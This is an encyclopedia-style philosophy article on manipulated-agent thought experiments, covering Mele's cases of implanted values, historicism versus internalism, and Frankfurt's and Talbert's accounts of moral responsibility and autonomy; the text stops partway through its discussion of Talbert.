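# Manipulated Agents and the Ownership of Implanted Values

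## What are manipulated-agent cases, and what does it mean to call a value one's own?

A manipulated agent is a character in a philosophical thought experiment whose values or reasoning someone else has covertly altered or designed. Philosophers use such characters to test theories of moral responsibility in work on free will, and theories of self-government in work on autonomy. In both fields the cases raise the question of what makes a value a person's own.

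The following case follows the usual pattern, which owes much to the philosopher Alfred Mele. Hanna is a cellist who cares about music more than anything else and has never thought much about money. One night, while she sleeps, a team of neuroscientists replaces her devotion to music with a devotion to getting rich. They leave her memory, intelligence and reasoning unchanged. In the morning she is surprised to find that she has no wish to practise. She thinks this over and sees nothing wrong with it, given what she now cares about. She cancels the free recital she had promised a hospice for that afternoon and spends the day arranging to sell her cello. Months later, one of the neuroscientists tells her what the team did.

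Were the values Hanna acted on the day of the cancelled recital her own? Are they her own after she learns that her love of money came from a laboratory? Philosophers have written far more about the first question, because most of them have wanted to know whether to blame the victim for what she does in ignorance. *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (2011) describes the standard case as typically covert, meaning that the victim knows nothing of the influence, so the story ends before she finds out.

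Both questions assume that the woman who wakes up is still Hanna. Some philosophers doubt that a person could survive so large a change of character. Others, including Mele, argue that she could, as De Marco and Cyr note in their survey *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*.

### The basic terms

A value is a lasting concern that guides what a person does. She wants what she values and takes it to be worth wanting. An end is something she values for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Music was an end for Hanna. Money used to be a means of paying for strings and rent, but it has become an end for her.

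An implanted value comes from a process that bypasses the person's capacities to assess, accept or reject the value. A friend who persuaded Hanna to care about money, using arguments she could have answered, would have changed her values without bypassing these capacities.

Most manipulated-agent cases come from the dispute over determinism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* entry defines determinism as the thesis that a complete description of the universe at some past moment, together with all the laws of nature, entails a unique future. This doesn't imply that anyone can predict that future, since nobody knows the full description and all the laws or could do the calculation.

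Compatibilists hold that people can be free and morally responsible even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this. Hanna matters to the dispute because, if determinism is true, everyone's values trace back to things outside their control. An incompatibilist can then ask what makes Hanna's position any worse than anyone else's.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a person's history affects which values are her own. Suppose Hanna has a neighbour, Greta, who also lives for money and whose present psychology matches Hanna's in every relevant respect. Greta became this way over twenty years, through choices she thought about and could have made differently. Internalists hold that ownership of a value depends only on the person's present psychology, so they must give Hanna and Greta the same verdict. Historicists hold that ownership also depends on how the person came to have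 the value, so they can say that the love of money is Greta's own but not Hanna's. (Mele's best-known pair of characters, Sally and Chuck, differ in roughly this way.) A philosopher can be an internalist about one sort of ownership and a historicist about another, so the labels mean little unless she says which sort she is discussing.

### Neuroscientists, goddesses and storms

Hanna's story is a case of mid-life manipulation, in which someone alters the values of a person who already has a character. In a case of original design, someone arranges a person's future character before he exists or at the start of his life. In Mele's example, the goddess Diana creates a zygote knowing that, given the state of the world and the laws of nature, the man who grows from it will perform a certain action thirty years later. Values can also change through natural forces, without a designer. De Marco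 and Cyr describe Natalie, a gentle woman who acquires the values of a killer overnight because of a freak electromagnetic storm.

These variations separate features that occur together in Hanna's case. Diana doesn't override an earlier character, because the man she creates has none. She finishes her work before he is born, and his capacities then develop and operate much as anyone's do, so nothing bypasses them. Some writers conclude that this is not manipulation in the strict sense, though it is often said that the point matters little to the argument. Natalie did have an earlier character, which the storm erased, but nobody was using her. So a philosopher who excuses Hanna because other people used her has to decide what to say about Natalie, and one who excuses her because the change bypassed her judgment has to decide what to say about the man Diana made.

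De Marco and Cyr observe that natural-force stories tend to be variations on the mid-life kind. A natural-force story about a zygote would just describe how everyone starts, as a zygote put together by blind forces.

### Four things "her own value" can mean

People who disagree about whether Hanna's love of money is "really hers" may not be disagreeing about the same thing. The phrase can make at least four claims:

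1. Possession: she has the value and acts on it.
2. Responsibility: she is open to praise or blame for acting on it.
3. Autonomy: in holding it she governs herself.
4. Her good: satisfying it is good for her.

Possession is the easiest to grant. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, describes a broad sense in which everything in a person's conscious life belongs to her, along with whatever figures in the best explanation of her behaviour. The cause makes no difference, so if neuroscientists produce a desire by stimulating someone's brain, the desire is hers just as her itches and pains are. Hanna's love of money is hers in this sense.

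A more demanding version of possession still doesn't depend on approval. In *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, Sayre-McCord and Smith begin from the thought that people can recognise as part of themselves things they would rather be without. An alcoholic may sincerely want not to act on her desire to drink, yet that desire may be so central to who she is that she could not honestly disown it. They propose that beliefs and desires are a person's own when they are stable enough to be characteristic of her. They give most weight to whether the attitude would survive new experience, new information and reflection. They work this out first for belief, and allow that a belief can be robust for good reasons, such as careful weighing of evidence, or bad ones, such as wishful thinking.

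This gives a less obvious answer in Hanna's case. On the first morning nobody can tell whether the love of money is hers in this sense, because nobody yet knows how well it would hold up. If the neuroscientists did thorough work, it may be as firm as any of her other values. But it would also have to survive her learning where it came from, so whether she owns it now may depend partly on how she would respond to that discovery.

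It is harder to say whether Hanna is responsible. The debate concerns direct responsibility, which a person has for an action without inheriting it from something she did earlier. A drunk driver's responsibility for a crash, by contrast, may come from his responsibility for drinking. Hanna did nothing earlier that led to her change, so if she is to blame for letting the hospice down, she is directly to blame. Many people judge victims like her not responsible.

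Scanlon's view supports the opposite conclusion, at least about what Hanna is like. He imagines a neuroscientist who makes a man briefly feel deep hatred of certain people. He thinks this has no moral significance, partly because anyone would react to the stimulus in the same way, so the reaction reveals nothing about this man. Then he supposes that the change lasts, so that the man is angry whenever he hears that things are going well for those people. Scanlon concludes that the man has become a worse person, because the attitude's content matters, not its origin. The same would be true if the hatred had grown out of some bitter disappointment, and it is true even if the man rejects the hatred on reflection.

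If that is right, Hanna has become a greedier person, and more clearly so than Scanlon's man has become a hateful one, since she endorses what she feels. It may not follow that she deserves blame. For Scanlon, a person is responsible for an attitude if it is a proper ground for appraising them. Someone who thinks blame requires more than this could accept everything he says about the man's character and still excuse Hanna for the cancelled recital.

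The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* entry divides the requirements for personal autonomy into competency conditions, such as self-control, logical ability and a good memory, and authenticity conditions, which concern finding out what one is really committed to. Hanna keeps all her competencies, so if she lacks autonomy, it is because what she now wants is not authentic. Autonomy also doesn't carry much moral weight by itself, since on most accounts a villain can be autonomous.

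This leaves room for different answers about autonomy and blame. John Martin Fischer, a compatibilist about responsibility, argues that people who feel that something is missing in these stories are responding to the victim's lack of autonomy, and that responsibility doesn't require autonomy. On that view, Hanna could be blameworthy for breaking her promise even if the value that led her to break it was not her own in the sense that matters for self-government.

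A further question is whether the change is good for her. Suppose she gets rich. Someone who thinks a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants will say that this benefits her, while someone who thinks her good lay in music will say that she has lost nearly everything, even though she is now rich. Neither answer is about blame, and neither follows from a verdict on autonomy. If the team had left her love of music alone and added a love of swimming, it would be natural to think that swimming was good for her without supposing that she came by the taste autonomously.

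So it is consistent to say that the new Hanna has the value, is to blame for acting on it, does not govern herself in holding it, and does not benefit from satisfying it. Other combinations are consistent too. An argument that establishes one of these claims needs a further premise to establish any of the others, and the literature doesn't always supply one.

### Frankfurt's account and the cases against it

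Older compatibilists such as Thomas Hobbes and David Hume had a simple account of freedom, on which a person is free if nothing stops her from doing what she wants. De Marco and Cyr count Richard Taylor, writing in 1963, and Michael Slote, writing in 1980, among the earliest to use manipulation against compatibilists. At that stage the cases served as counterexamples to particular accounts of freedom, each describing someone who met an account's condition but wasn't free. Hanna could serve as a counterexample to the simple account, because nothing stops her from doing what she wants, but the neuroscientists produced those wants.

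The simple account has trouble even in cases without manipulation. A smoker who lights a cigarette is doing what he wants, but he may strongly wish he didn't want it. Harry Frankfurt's article "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) addressed this problem by examining the structure of a person's desires, and it became the model for a family of views.

Pomona College course notes on the article summarize its definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A person's will is the first-order desire that moves her to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a desire that a certain first-order desire be one's will. In Frankfurt's example, a doctor who treats addicts would like to feel their craving in order to understand it. He wants to have the desire for the drug but doesn't want it to move him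 to act, so he has a second-order desire without the corresponding volition. Frankfurt thinks second-order volitions are what make a creature a person. A creature without them, which he calls a wanton, may reason quite well about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act.

He then compares three addicts. The unwilling addict wants his desire for the drug not to move him, but it does anyway. He can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. The wanton addict has no view about which desire should win. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would not want to change it.

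Frankfurt uses the willing addict to separate two kinds of freedom. Freedom of the will is the ability to have the will one wants, and the willing addict lacks it because his craving would move him whatever he thought of it. But he acts freely, because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by, and acting freely is all that Frankfurt requires for moral responsibility. Philosophers came to use the word "identification" for taking a desire as one's own, which the willing addict does and the unwilling addict doesn't.

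Hanna's neuroscientists can easily satisfy this account by installing, along with the love of money, a wish to be moved by it. The two levels of desire will then agree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with a woman brainwashed into wanting her desire to go running to be her will. She has free will on the account as stated, because it doesn't depend on how she got her desires.

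Frankfurt writes in his article that a person feels the lack of freedom of the will when he is aware that the agreement between his will and his second-order volitions is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". Hanna's agreement is not her own doing either. So, on the 1971 account, she arguably resembles the willing addict, in that she lacks freedom of the will yet acts freely and is responsible. However, Frankfurt's remark describes someone who is aware that the agreement is not his own doing, and on the first day Hanna is not aware of this. Frankfurt later accepted that a manipulated person can be responsible.

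Later versions of the hierarchical account address a different problem: a second-order desire is just another desire, and a person may be at odds with it too. Frankfurt answered by requiring that she be satisfied with the higher-order desire, with no still higher desire opposing it. Gary Watson proposed that the endorsing attitude must express her judgment about what is worth doing. Michael Bratman proposed that it is a policy of treating the desire as providing a reason. Each proposal better describes a person who endorses what she wants. But a team that can give Hanna a desire can presumably give her a judgment or a policy too, and in the story she already judges money worth pursuing.

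In the 1980s, the incompatibilist Robert Kane named this sort of influence covert non-constraining control. The victim does what he wants and intends, so nothing constrains him, but someone else has planned and arranged what he wants and intends. This does not require brain surgery. As Murray and Lombrozo (2017) point out, Kane used the citizens of *Walden Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a community that shapes its members by behavioural conditioning.

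His definition covers both mid-life manipulation and original design. On the older accounts, a person is unfree when an obstacle keeps her from what she wants, and on Frankfurt's, when her desires conflict. Covert non-constraining control can work without either, which is why the cases trouble so many compatibilists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* lists Frankfurt's, Susan Wolf's and Fischer's views among those that face the problem. From the 1990s, Derk Pereboom used such cases, including one in which neuroscientists prompt Professor Plum to kill, to argue against compatibilism in general. Mele used them to ask what a person's history contributes to her responsibility and autonomy.

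## What do Mele's cases of implanted values show?

Mele uses two pairs of characters to argue that a person's past bears on whether her values are her own. The philosophers Ann and Beth appear in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), which is about self-government, and the killers Chuck and Sally appear in *Manipulated Agents* (2019), which is about responsibility. The two pairs concern different kinds of ownership, and between the books Mele changed his account of what is wrong with the victim's past.

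### Ann and Beth

Ann works on philosophy twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy. After years of careful thought, she believes that long days in the office would destroy the breadth and richness of her life. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists, who conclude that Ann is so productive because of how she ranks her values. He also hires brainwashers, who give Beth the same ranking and eradicate all her competing values.

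In *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, Cyr adapts the version of the case that Mele published in 2006. In Cyr's version, Beth stays at the office into the evening to review a journal manuscript, which she would not have done before. This makes it a case about responsibility, since one can ask whether Beth deserves credit for the review. In his 1995 book, Mele asked whether she governs herself in living as she now does.

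Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, counts believing that something is good as part of valuing it. So the brainwashers have given Beth the belief that long days of philosophy are good, as well as an urge to work, and she has no remaining values that would lead her to doubt that belief. She can still reflect on her life. But Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, points out that a manipulator can make the new values so central that the victim mostly uses them to judge other things and seldom judges the values themselves. If Beth asks herself whether she should have gone home at five, she answers using values that rank philosophy first.

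### The argument from the twins

Mele calls Beth a psychological twin of Ann. The argument about autonomy runs as follows:

1. After the brainwashing, Ann and Beth are alike in every present psychological respect that bears on whether their devotion to philosophy is autonomous.
2. Ann's devotion is autonomous and Beth's is not.
3. So autonomy depends on something besides present psychology.
4. The only other relevant difference between them is how each woman came by her devotion.
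5. So autonomy depends partly on a person's history.

An internalist might deny that the women are alike. Beth remembers a different life, so her memories, unlike Ann's, fit her values badly. Perhaps this present mismatch, rather than the brainwashing, makes Beth's devotion seem not her own.

One of Mele's statements of his view doesn't depend on comparing two people. He calls the view externalism, his name for historicism, and states it for direct responsibility. A person's internal condition consists of all the psychological truths about her at a time that leave open how she came to be that way. According to externalism, people are sometimes responsible for an action partly because of how they came to be in the internal condition that produced it. In such cases, there is some other way they could have come to be in that same condition that would have left them not responsible for the same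 action. For Ann, the comparison is with a version of her who acquired her whole present psychology overnight in a laboratory, including apparent memories of a studious youth that fit her values perfectly. Someone who still thinks that this Ann deserves no credit for her work is relying on her history.

Internalists more often deny that Beth's devotion is any less her own than Ann's. Frankfurt did so for responsibility, holding that it doesn't matter how a person got a desire if he is wholeheartedly behind it and it is well integrated with the rest of his mind. He can consistently reject the argument, because it starts from a judgment about Beth that he doesn't share.

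One could also accept that the women differ in autonomy but explain the difference by something other than history. Weimer notes that Mele considered whether ownership depends on there being good reasons, independent of the person, for her to identify with the value. Mele rejected this because it departs from the root idea of autonomy as self-rule. It also wouldn't help much here, since philosophy is presumably as worthwhile when Beth does it as when Ann does. Another option is to ask how each woman would respond if she learned how she had acquired the value. Weimer doubts that this can distinguish psychological twins, because their present psychology determines the response.

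### The 1995 condition: compelled attitudes

Not every outside influence on a person's values makes them foreign to her, so Mele had to say what was wrong with Beth's history. His answer in 1995 was that Beth is "compelled" to have her new values, in a technical sense. The condition applies to what philosophers call pro-attitudes, a broad class that includes desires, preferences and values. As Weimer reports it, a person is compelled to have such an attitude if four things are true:

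1. She came to have it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life.
2. As a result of the bypassing, she is practically unable to shed it.
3. She did not arrange or perform the bypassing herself.
4. She neither has nor earlier had other pro-attitudes that would support her identifying with it, not counting any that are themselves practically unsheddable products of bypassing she did not ask for.

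Mele held that a person has an attitude autonomously only if she has it authentically, and that she does not authentically possess a compelled attitude.

These capacities include the ability to assess and revise one's values rationally and to identify with values on the basis of informed, critical reflection. The brainwashers bypassed these abilities without damaging them, so Beth still has them all the next morning.

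A value is practically unsheddable for a person during some period if her psychology prevents her from bringing about the conditions that would enable her to shed it, and those conditions won't arise otherwise. Mele's example is a father so devoted to his children that he can't uproot his parental values. Suppose the CIA convinced him that it would make his children flourish if he stopped caring about them and destroy their lives if he didn't. He would then have a decisive reason to try to shed those values, and perhaps he could. But he isn't going to arrange such a threat, and the CIA isn't going to make one, so the values are practically unsheddable for him.

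Few people would deny that the father's love for his children is his own. On Mele's condition it isn't compelled, because it didn't come about by bypassing. Weimer makes the same point with Martin Luther, who reportedly said at the Diet of Worms that he could not abandon his protest. Luther may have been unable to give up his values at that moment, but this does not suggest that they belonged to someone else. Bypassing alone isn't enough for compulsion either, since the 1995 condition would not count Beth as compelled to have her new ranking of values if she could easily have got rid of it.

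The other two clauses deal with exceptions. A man who pays a hypnotist to make him dislike cigarettes has arranged the bypassing himself, so the dislike isn't compelled. The clause about supporting attitudes would apply if the neuroscientists had left Hanna's love of music alone and added a passion for singing. Her devotion to music would support her identifying with the new passion, so she would not be compelled to have it, even though nobody asked her. Beth's new values also support one another, but the condition excludes this support because they all came from the same brainwashing. Without the exclusion, any team could avoid the condition by implanting a few extra attitudes that support the main one.

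Mele offered this as one way in which an attitude can fail to be autonomous and left room for others. (Weimer thinks he needs at least one more, to cover attitudes that a person deliberately develops and later can't get rid of, such as an addiction.)

### "One Bad Day"

Mele's later pair of characters act on much worse values. One of them, Chuck, enjoys killing people. When he was much younger he enjoyed torturing animals, but he wasn't wholeheartedly behind it. He freely set out to change that by torturing more animals and mercilessly bullying vulnerable people, and he was responsible for doing so. His strategy worked, and today he stalked and killed a homeless man called Don.

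Sally also made her own character. As a teenager she came to see herself, with some justification, as self-centred, petty and somewhat cruel. She worked hard to improve and became one of the kindest, gentlest people on Earth. By the night the story starts, her values leave no room for even a desire to do anyone serious bodily harm.

A team of psychologists has discovered the values that drive Chuck. While she sleeps, they erase her competing values and implant his, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to stalk and kill a neighbour, George. She has always found George unpleasant, but the desire greatly surprises her. She reflects on it and judges, correctly, that it is fully in line with her values. She sees no good reason not to kill him, provided she can get away with it, so she makes a plan and kills him that afternoon. When she falls asleep that night, the psychologists undo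 everything they did to her.

Mele judges that Chuck is responsible for killing Don and that Sally is not responsible for killing George. Cyr notes in *Review of Alfred Mele’s Manipulated Agents* that a brief appendix to the book covers experiments with similar cases, in which most participants seem to agree with Mele.

Mele chose the details so that internalist theories would have trouble excusing Sally. If the psychologists had left her kindness in place, part of her would have opposed killing George, and Frankfurt could have excused her as he excuses the unwilling addict. With the competing values gone, she has no reservations. Her surprise shows that she noticed the change and had a chance to think about it, so she did not act in a daze or on impulse. Because her desire to kill George fits her other values, it also meets Frankfurt's requirement that a desire be well integrated with the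 rest of the mind.

Because the change is reversed that night, Sally has the implanted values for only one day, which leaves her little time to rethink them or make them her own by living with them. But the internalist Manuel Vargas considers a version of Beth who becomes evil for a single day, and she seems to him responsible for what she does that day, even if she is her old self the next.

### From unsheddable values to radical reversal

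Mele no longer uses the phrase "unsheddable values" in his 2019 account. Cyr explains in his review that Mele had been arguing for years with Michael McKenna, a compatibilist who has defended internalism without fully committing to it. Mele admits that their exchanges "have not quite clicked" and accepts some responsibility because his terminology had caused confusion.

Mele always used "unsheddable" for a value that a person cannot shed during a particular period, though the term could mislead readers into thinking she can never lose it. A value might be unsheddable in the five minutes someone has to make a decision but sheddable over five years. The idea also shifts attention away from what Sally does to George and toward whether she could change her character, which she had no wish to do that afternoon.

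In place of the old phrase, Mele offers what he calls the radical reversal suggestion. Before the change, Sally's character was good enough that killing George was not even an option for her, and she was to a significant extent responsible for having that character. Mele suggests that these facts, together with the history that made her responsible for that character, her values and abilities after the change, and whatever accounts for the killing, are enough to make her not responsible for killing George.

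He also gives a general condition. A person does not act freely, and is not responsible for what he does, if all of the following are true:

1. For years, until manipulators got to him, his values ruled out his acquiring even a desire to do that sort of thing.
2. He was responsible for having those long-standing values.
3. Very recent manipulation, to which he did not consent and for which he is not responsible, suddenly and radically transformed his values so that the action attracted him.
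4. The transformation ensures one of two things. Either he can refrain, but only because of values that came from the manipulation and are radically unlike any that it erased, or his new values leave him unable to refrain in the way that Luther was unable to recant.

The last clause replaces the talk of shedding. Suppose Sally could have stopped herself from killing George, but only because she was saving her energy for a victim she disliked more. Then her ability to refrain came entirely from Chuck's values. Nothing in her old character could have helped her, and that seems to be what Mele wants the clause to capture.

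The condition is narrow enough to allow that people are sometimes responsible for acting on something a manipulator put into their heads. In one of Mele's examples, Carl has resolved to give up snacks for six months. He has a couple of medium-strength urges a day and gives in on about one day in ten. A manipulator flashes a subliminal message that produces one more such urge, and Carl eats a snack. Mele thinks it plausible that Carl is responsible for eating it, provided that he is responsible when he gives in to his ordinary urges. Carl's values never ruled out wanting a snack, and the message didn't transform them.

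Cyr uses this case against Mele in his paper on history. A series of cases could start with Carl's extra urge and end with someone remaking Carl as thoroughly as the brainwashers remade Beth, with each step only slightly more intrusive than the last. If Carl is fully responsible at the start and not responsible at all at the end, there may have to be a sharp cutoff somewhere, and it's hard to believe that any small step could matter so much. Cyr prefers to say that manipulation reduces responsibility by degrees. Mele could perhaps allow for degrees too, since his condition describes only an extreme case and leaves milder ones open.

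The condition also lists the facts that excuse Sally without explaining why they excuse her. It leaves open whether she would still be excused if she had been a little less kind beforehand, or a little less responsible for being kind. But Mele's aims are limited. If the past of even one person in Sally's position keeps her from being responsible, then internalism about direct responsibility is false, whatever the full theory is.

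### Is the killer still Sally?

Mele assumes that the woman who kills George is the same woman who went to bed the night before. A critic can reply that the psychologists destroyed Sally and put someone else in her body. In that case Sally is innocent because she didn't kill George, and the history of the killer's values is irrelevant.

Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers agree with Mele that a person's past can affect her responsibility and that she can survive a change like this. One reason to agree is that Sally keeps her memories, and her surprise makes sense only because she remembers never having wanted to hurt George. Adults also differ at least as much in character from the small children they once were, and we don't usually conclude that the children have ceased to exist. When people say that someone "became a different person" after a war or a divorce, they normally mean that the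 same person has changed. The critic also has to explain how Sally, if she ceased to exist in the early hours, came back into existence at bedtime.

These considerations may not persuade a philosopher who thinks a person's survival consists in the gradual development of her character, since Sally's character changed all at once. But the objection is much weaker in Beth's case. She has come to care more about her job than about her other interests, and hardly anyone would say she no longer exists. So someone who accepts Mele's judgment about Beth can grant the objection about Sally and still conclude that history matters.

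The objection would not show that internalism is true either. If the killer is a newcomer, she has no past as an agent, and it is an open question whether such an agent is responsible for what she does.

### A history of the wrong kind or a history of the right kind

Mele doesn't think history always matters to responsibility. He imagines Mabel, who can immediately undo any mental change that manipulators produce in her. In a review, Cyr says it is plausible that Mabel would be responsible for her actions no matter what her history was. That counts against what Mele calls unconditional externalism, the view that a person's present state of mind is never enough on its own to make them responsible. Cyr adds that the usual debate is about people like us, who don't have Mabel's powers.

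Mabel's responsibility may depend on how we imagine her case. Suppose the psychologists give her all of Chuck's values and erase her own. She can undo the change at once, but she may no longer have a motive to. If she looks back on her old values when she wakes up and chooses between them and the new ones, she seems much more responsible than Sally. If she starts planning a murder without reflecting, it is less obvious that her unused power makes a difference.

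Another of Mele's characters, Athena, magically comes into existence as an adult with beliefs, desires and values, and with the ability to shed any of her pro-attitudes. In 1995 Mele argued that, other things being equal, nothing prevents her from having those attitudes autonomously. If she does have them autonomously, it seems she can be responsible for what she does in her first moment, when she has no past as an agent.

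Because of cases like this, Mele defends only a negative historical condition, on which a person is responsible for an action only if she lacks a certain kind of history, the kind his 2019 condition describes. A positive condition requires her to have a certain kind of history, such as one in which she formed or accepted her values in an appropriate way. As Mele uses the term, every positive condition implies that nobody could be responsible for the first action she ever performed.

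The best-known positive condition comes from Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They hold that a person is directly responsible for an action only if the mechanism that leads to it, such as ordinary practical reasoning, is one she has made her own. She makes it her own by taking responsibility for it. To do that, she must see herself as an agent whose choices affect the world, see herself as a fair target for reactions such as gratitude and resentment, and base these beliefs on her evidence in an appropriate way. If an appropriate basis includes her experience of what followed from her past actions, she can meet this condition only if she has acted before.

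Mele's objection concerns a man called Phil, who has believed for years, on philosophical grounds, that nobody is a fair target for gratitude or resentment. Phil gives money to good causes and often spends Saturdays building houses for charity. One night a surgeon implants the opposite belief in him, without drawing on his past experience. The next morning Phil goes to the building site as usual, but he now thinks he deserves some credit. Mele doubts that most readers will be inclined to say Phil is not responsible for his good deed. Yet Phil fails the test, because he did not get his view of himself from his evidence.

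The case is a problem for Fischer and Ravizza's condition, but someone could propose a less demanding one. McKenna has suggested that the person need only have a history in which she underwent nothing that defeats responsibility, such as severe manipulation. Mele regards such a requirement as a very small addition to his own, because it adds only that the person has acted at least once before. He sees no need for the addition, and it would rule out Athena. McKenna has also explored a more substantial requirement, that a person must have had the opportunity to assess, endorse and sustain her values without interference that bypassed her ability to do so. This explains more clearly what Sally lacks, but it too seems to rule out anyone who starts life fully formed.

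Whether that is a fault depends on whether such beings are possible and could be responsible. Some philosophers, following Donald Davidson, think that Athena would at first have no thoughts, because thoughts need the right sort of causal history. So Mele also describes "minutelings". Scientists grow a human body that remains unconscious for years, then give it a copy of a real person's psychology, complete with false memories. The resulting being lives for at most a minute, long enough to make one morally important decision. Mele says he is agnostic about whether it is responsible for that decision. This is enough to explain his caution, but it also means that these cases do not refute positive conditions.

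Mele's 2019 condition doesn't cover some cases involving young children. He imagines Mike, a little rascal who would certainly have been unkind to a playmate, but who is kind because manipulators gave him a nice boy's values during the night. Mele is strongly disinclined to count Mike as responsible for his kindness, but he can't appeal to the 2019 condition, because Mike is too young to be responsible for any long-standing values. He appeals instead to how much the implanted values differ from the old ones, and to the fact that Mike had no chance of acting kindly without the manipulation. McKenna disagrees about children like Mike. He thinks it is just luck which values a child starts with, so it makes no difference whether they came from manipulators.

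### Chuck made kind

There is a way to excuse Sally from blame without mentioning her past. According to some theories, a person is responsible only if she can do the right thing for the right reasons. Sally plausibly lost that ability when she lost her kindness. Her present psychology would then explain why she is not to blame, and Mele's argument would lose its best example.

To test this explanation, Mele reverses the story. The manipulators give Chuck values like Sally's, and he goes on to do charitable deeds that would have been unthinkable to him the day before. He does the right thing for the right reasons, so on the theories just described he deserves praise. De Marco and Cyr report that some defenders of such theories, including Dana Nelkin and Ann Whittle, accept that he deserves it. They observe that many people will judge that Chuck deserves no credit, just as Sally seems to deserve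 no blame, and that these theories can't account for that judgment. Mele's historical condition applies to both characters in the same way.

The reversed story is also useful because it removes some of the pity readers feel for Sally, which might otherwise explain why they excuse her. But Chuck has murdered people for pleasure, so readers may be unwilling to praise him for anything, whatever they think about manipulation.

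In *Manipulated Agents*, a short Social Trends Institute interview about the book, Mele describes a less lurid case. Two fathers, George and Manny, are in very similar states of mind when each takes out a huge loan to pay for his daughter's education. George developed his admirable parental values over many years. Manny cared little about his daughter's welfare until the night before, when alien scientists replaced his values with ones like George's. Mele thinks George deserves credit for his decision and Manny does not.

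Manny has done nothing terrible, so distaste for him is unlikely to explain the verdict. People may still feel less sure about him than about Sally. His daughter has good reason to be glad of what he did, and it is easy to confuse being glad of an action with crediting the person who did it. Mele's 2019 condition also requires that Manny's old values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing, and it is unclear whether they did. A father who cares little about his daughter could still want to pay for her education, for example to impress the neighbours.

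## Could implanted values be the person's own from the start?

Mele's arguments begin from the judgment that Beth and Sally don't own their new values the way Ann and Chuck own theirs. Frankfurt never accepted this, and several philosophers have tried to show that he was right. If he was right, Hanna's love of money was hers on the morning she woke up with it, and she was to blame for letting the hospice down.

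### Frankfurt on manipulators

In 1975 the philosopher Don Locke objected that a devil or a neurologist could put someone into exactly the state of mind that Frankfurt required for free action. Frankfurt replied that it doesn't matter what causes a person to identify with the desires that move her. McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, quotes this reply and a blunter one that Frankfurt gave to Fischer in 2002. In the later reply, Frankfurt wrote that a manipulator may go beyond planting a few thoughts and feelings and give his victim a whole new character. In that case Frankfurt holds the victim responsible for what she chooses and does because of that character. He wrote that "the fact that someone is a pig warrants treating him like a pig", unless he is a pig against his will.

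Whether manipulators implant a few feelings or a whole character matters because Frankfurt requires a desire to fit with the rest of the person's mind. If the neuroscientists had left Hanna's love of music in place, her new craving for money would not fit. Because they removed that love, it does. On this view, a victim is more clearly responsible the more thoroughly the manipulators have changed her, which strikes many critics as backwards. Frankfurt could reply that we should expect this, because a large enough change leaves none of the old character for the new desires to conflict with.

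He thinks origins don't matter because circumstances outside our control shape all of us. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, defends this idea with a short story by Greg Egan. Mark, the narrator, has suffered since childhood from brain damage that left him unable to enjoy anything. Doctors repair it with a neural network modelled on the brains of four thousand dead men. At first he finds everything delightful. Then he learns to adjust his preferences with software and arranges to fall in love with a woman called Julia when she walks into the bookshop where he works. She leaves him when she finds out, because she doesn't want a relationship with four thousand dead men. Mark decides that his parents and millions of ancestors are in his head too, so a few thousand more make little difference.

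Cyr argues that we all start out as agents with characters we had no control over, so if any of us can become free, it must be possible to act freely from a character we didn't control.

That seems correct, but it doesn't establish the internalist's conclusion about Beth. A child starts with very little character and revises it over time, whereas Beth had refined her character for years before the brainwashers destroyed it. Mele can agree that people don't control the character they start with and still hold that Beth's later history makes a difference.

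Frankfurt's claim also extends to autonomy. In a passage from his 1988 book that De Marco and Cyr quote, he says that when people act to gain a benefit or escape an injury, how autonomously they choose and how freely they act don't depend on the origin of the conditions that led them to choose. If that holds for Beth, she governs herself as fully as Ann does.

### What blame responds to

Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, agrees with Frankfurt about responsibility but thinks his appeal to higher-order desires left him open to an objection. If a person makes a desire her own by endorsing it from a higher level, one can always ask what makes the higher-level desire her own. The historicist will answer that it must have the right history.

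Talbert asks instead whether the person treats the desire as a reason to act. He takes his account of blame from P. F. Strawson, who described resentment and similar emotions as reactions to the good or ill will that people show us. Suppose a man knows that getting what he wants will unjustly injure his colleague, and he does it anyway. His choice expresses a judgment about how much the injury matters. The colleague can correctly recognize that judgment without knowing how the man came to weigh things as he does, and Talbert thinks recognizing it is enough to justify blame.

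Talbert can excuse some victims of manipulation without appealing to their past. In the thriller *The Manchurian Candidate*, brainwashers make soldiers speak and move in certain ways by bypassing their values, so what the soldiers do expresses no judgment of theirs. Talbert also discusses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, or to avoid silence, and he sees nothing good about the radio's being on. Talbert calls such a state an urge. If someone implanted an overwhelming urge to hurt people, the victim would not be to blame for acting on it, but neither would a person who developed the same urge naturally.

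Beth is different because her new values inform her judgments about how to live. She stays late at the office because she thinks philosophy is worth it. Talbert therefore counts philosophy as one of her ends from the first morning, whereas having the radio on is never an end for Quinn's man. He says that, in a sense, values can't fail to belong to the person who acts on them. He thinks it is more useful to ask whether the person who emerges from the manipulation is a moral agent.

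Talbert then imagines Beth, in her new zeal for success, deliberately injuring Ann to hold back Ann's research. A historicist could say that blaming Beth would be understandable for Ann, but not strictly reasonable. Talbert objects that Ann would then have to think of her injury as an accident, or as if a wild animal had mauled her, even though a calm and reflective person chose to hurt her.

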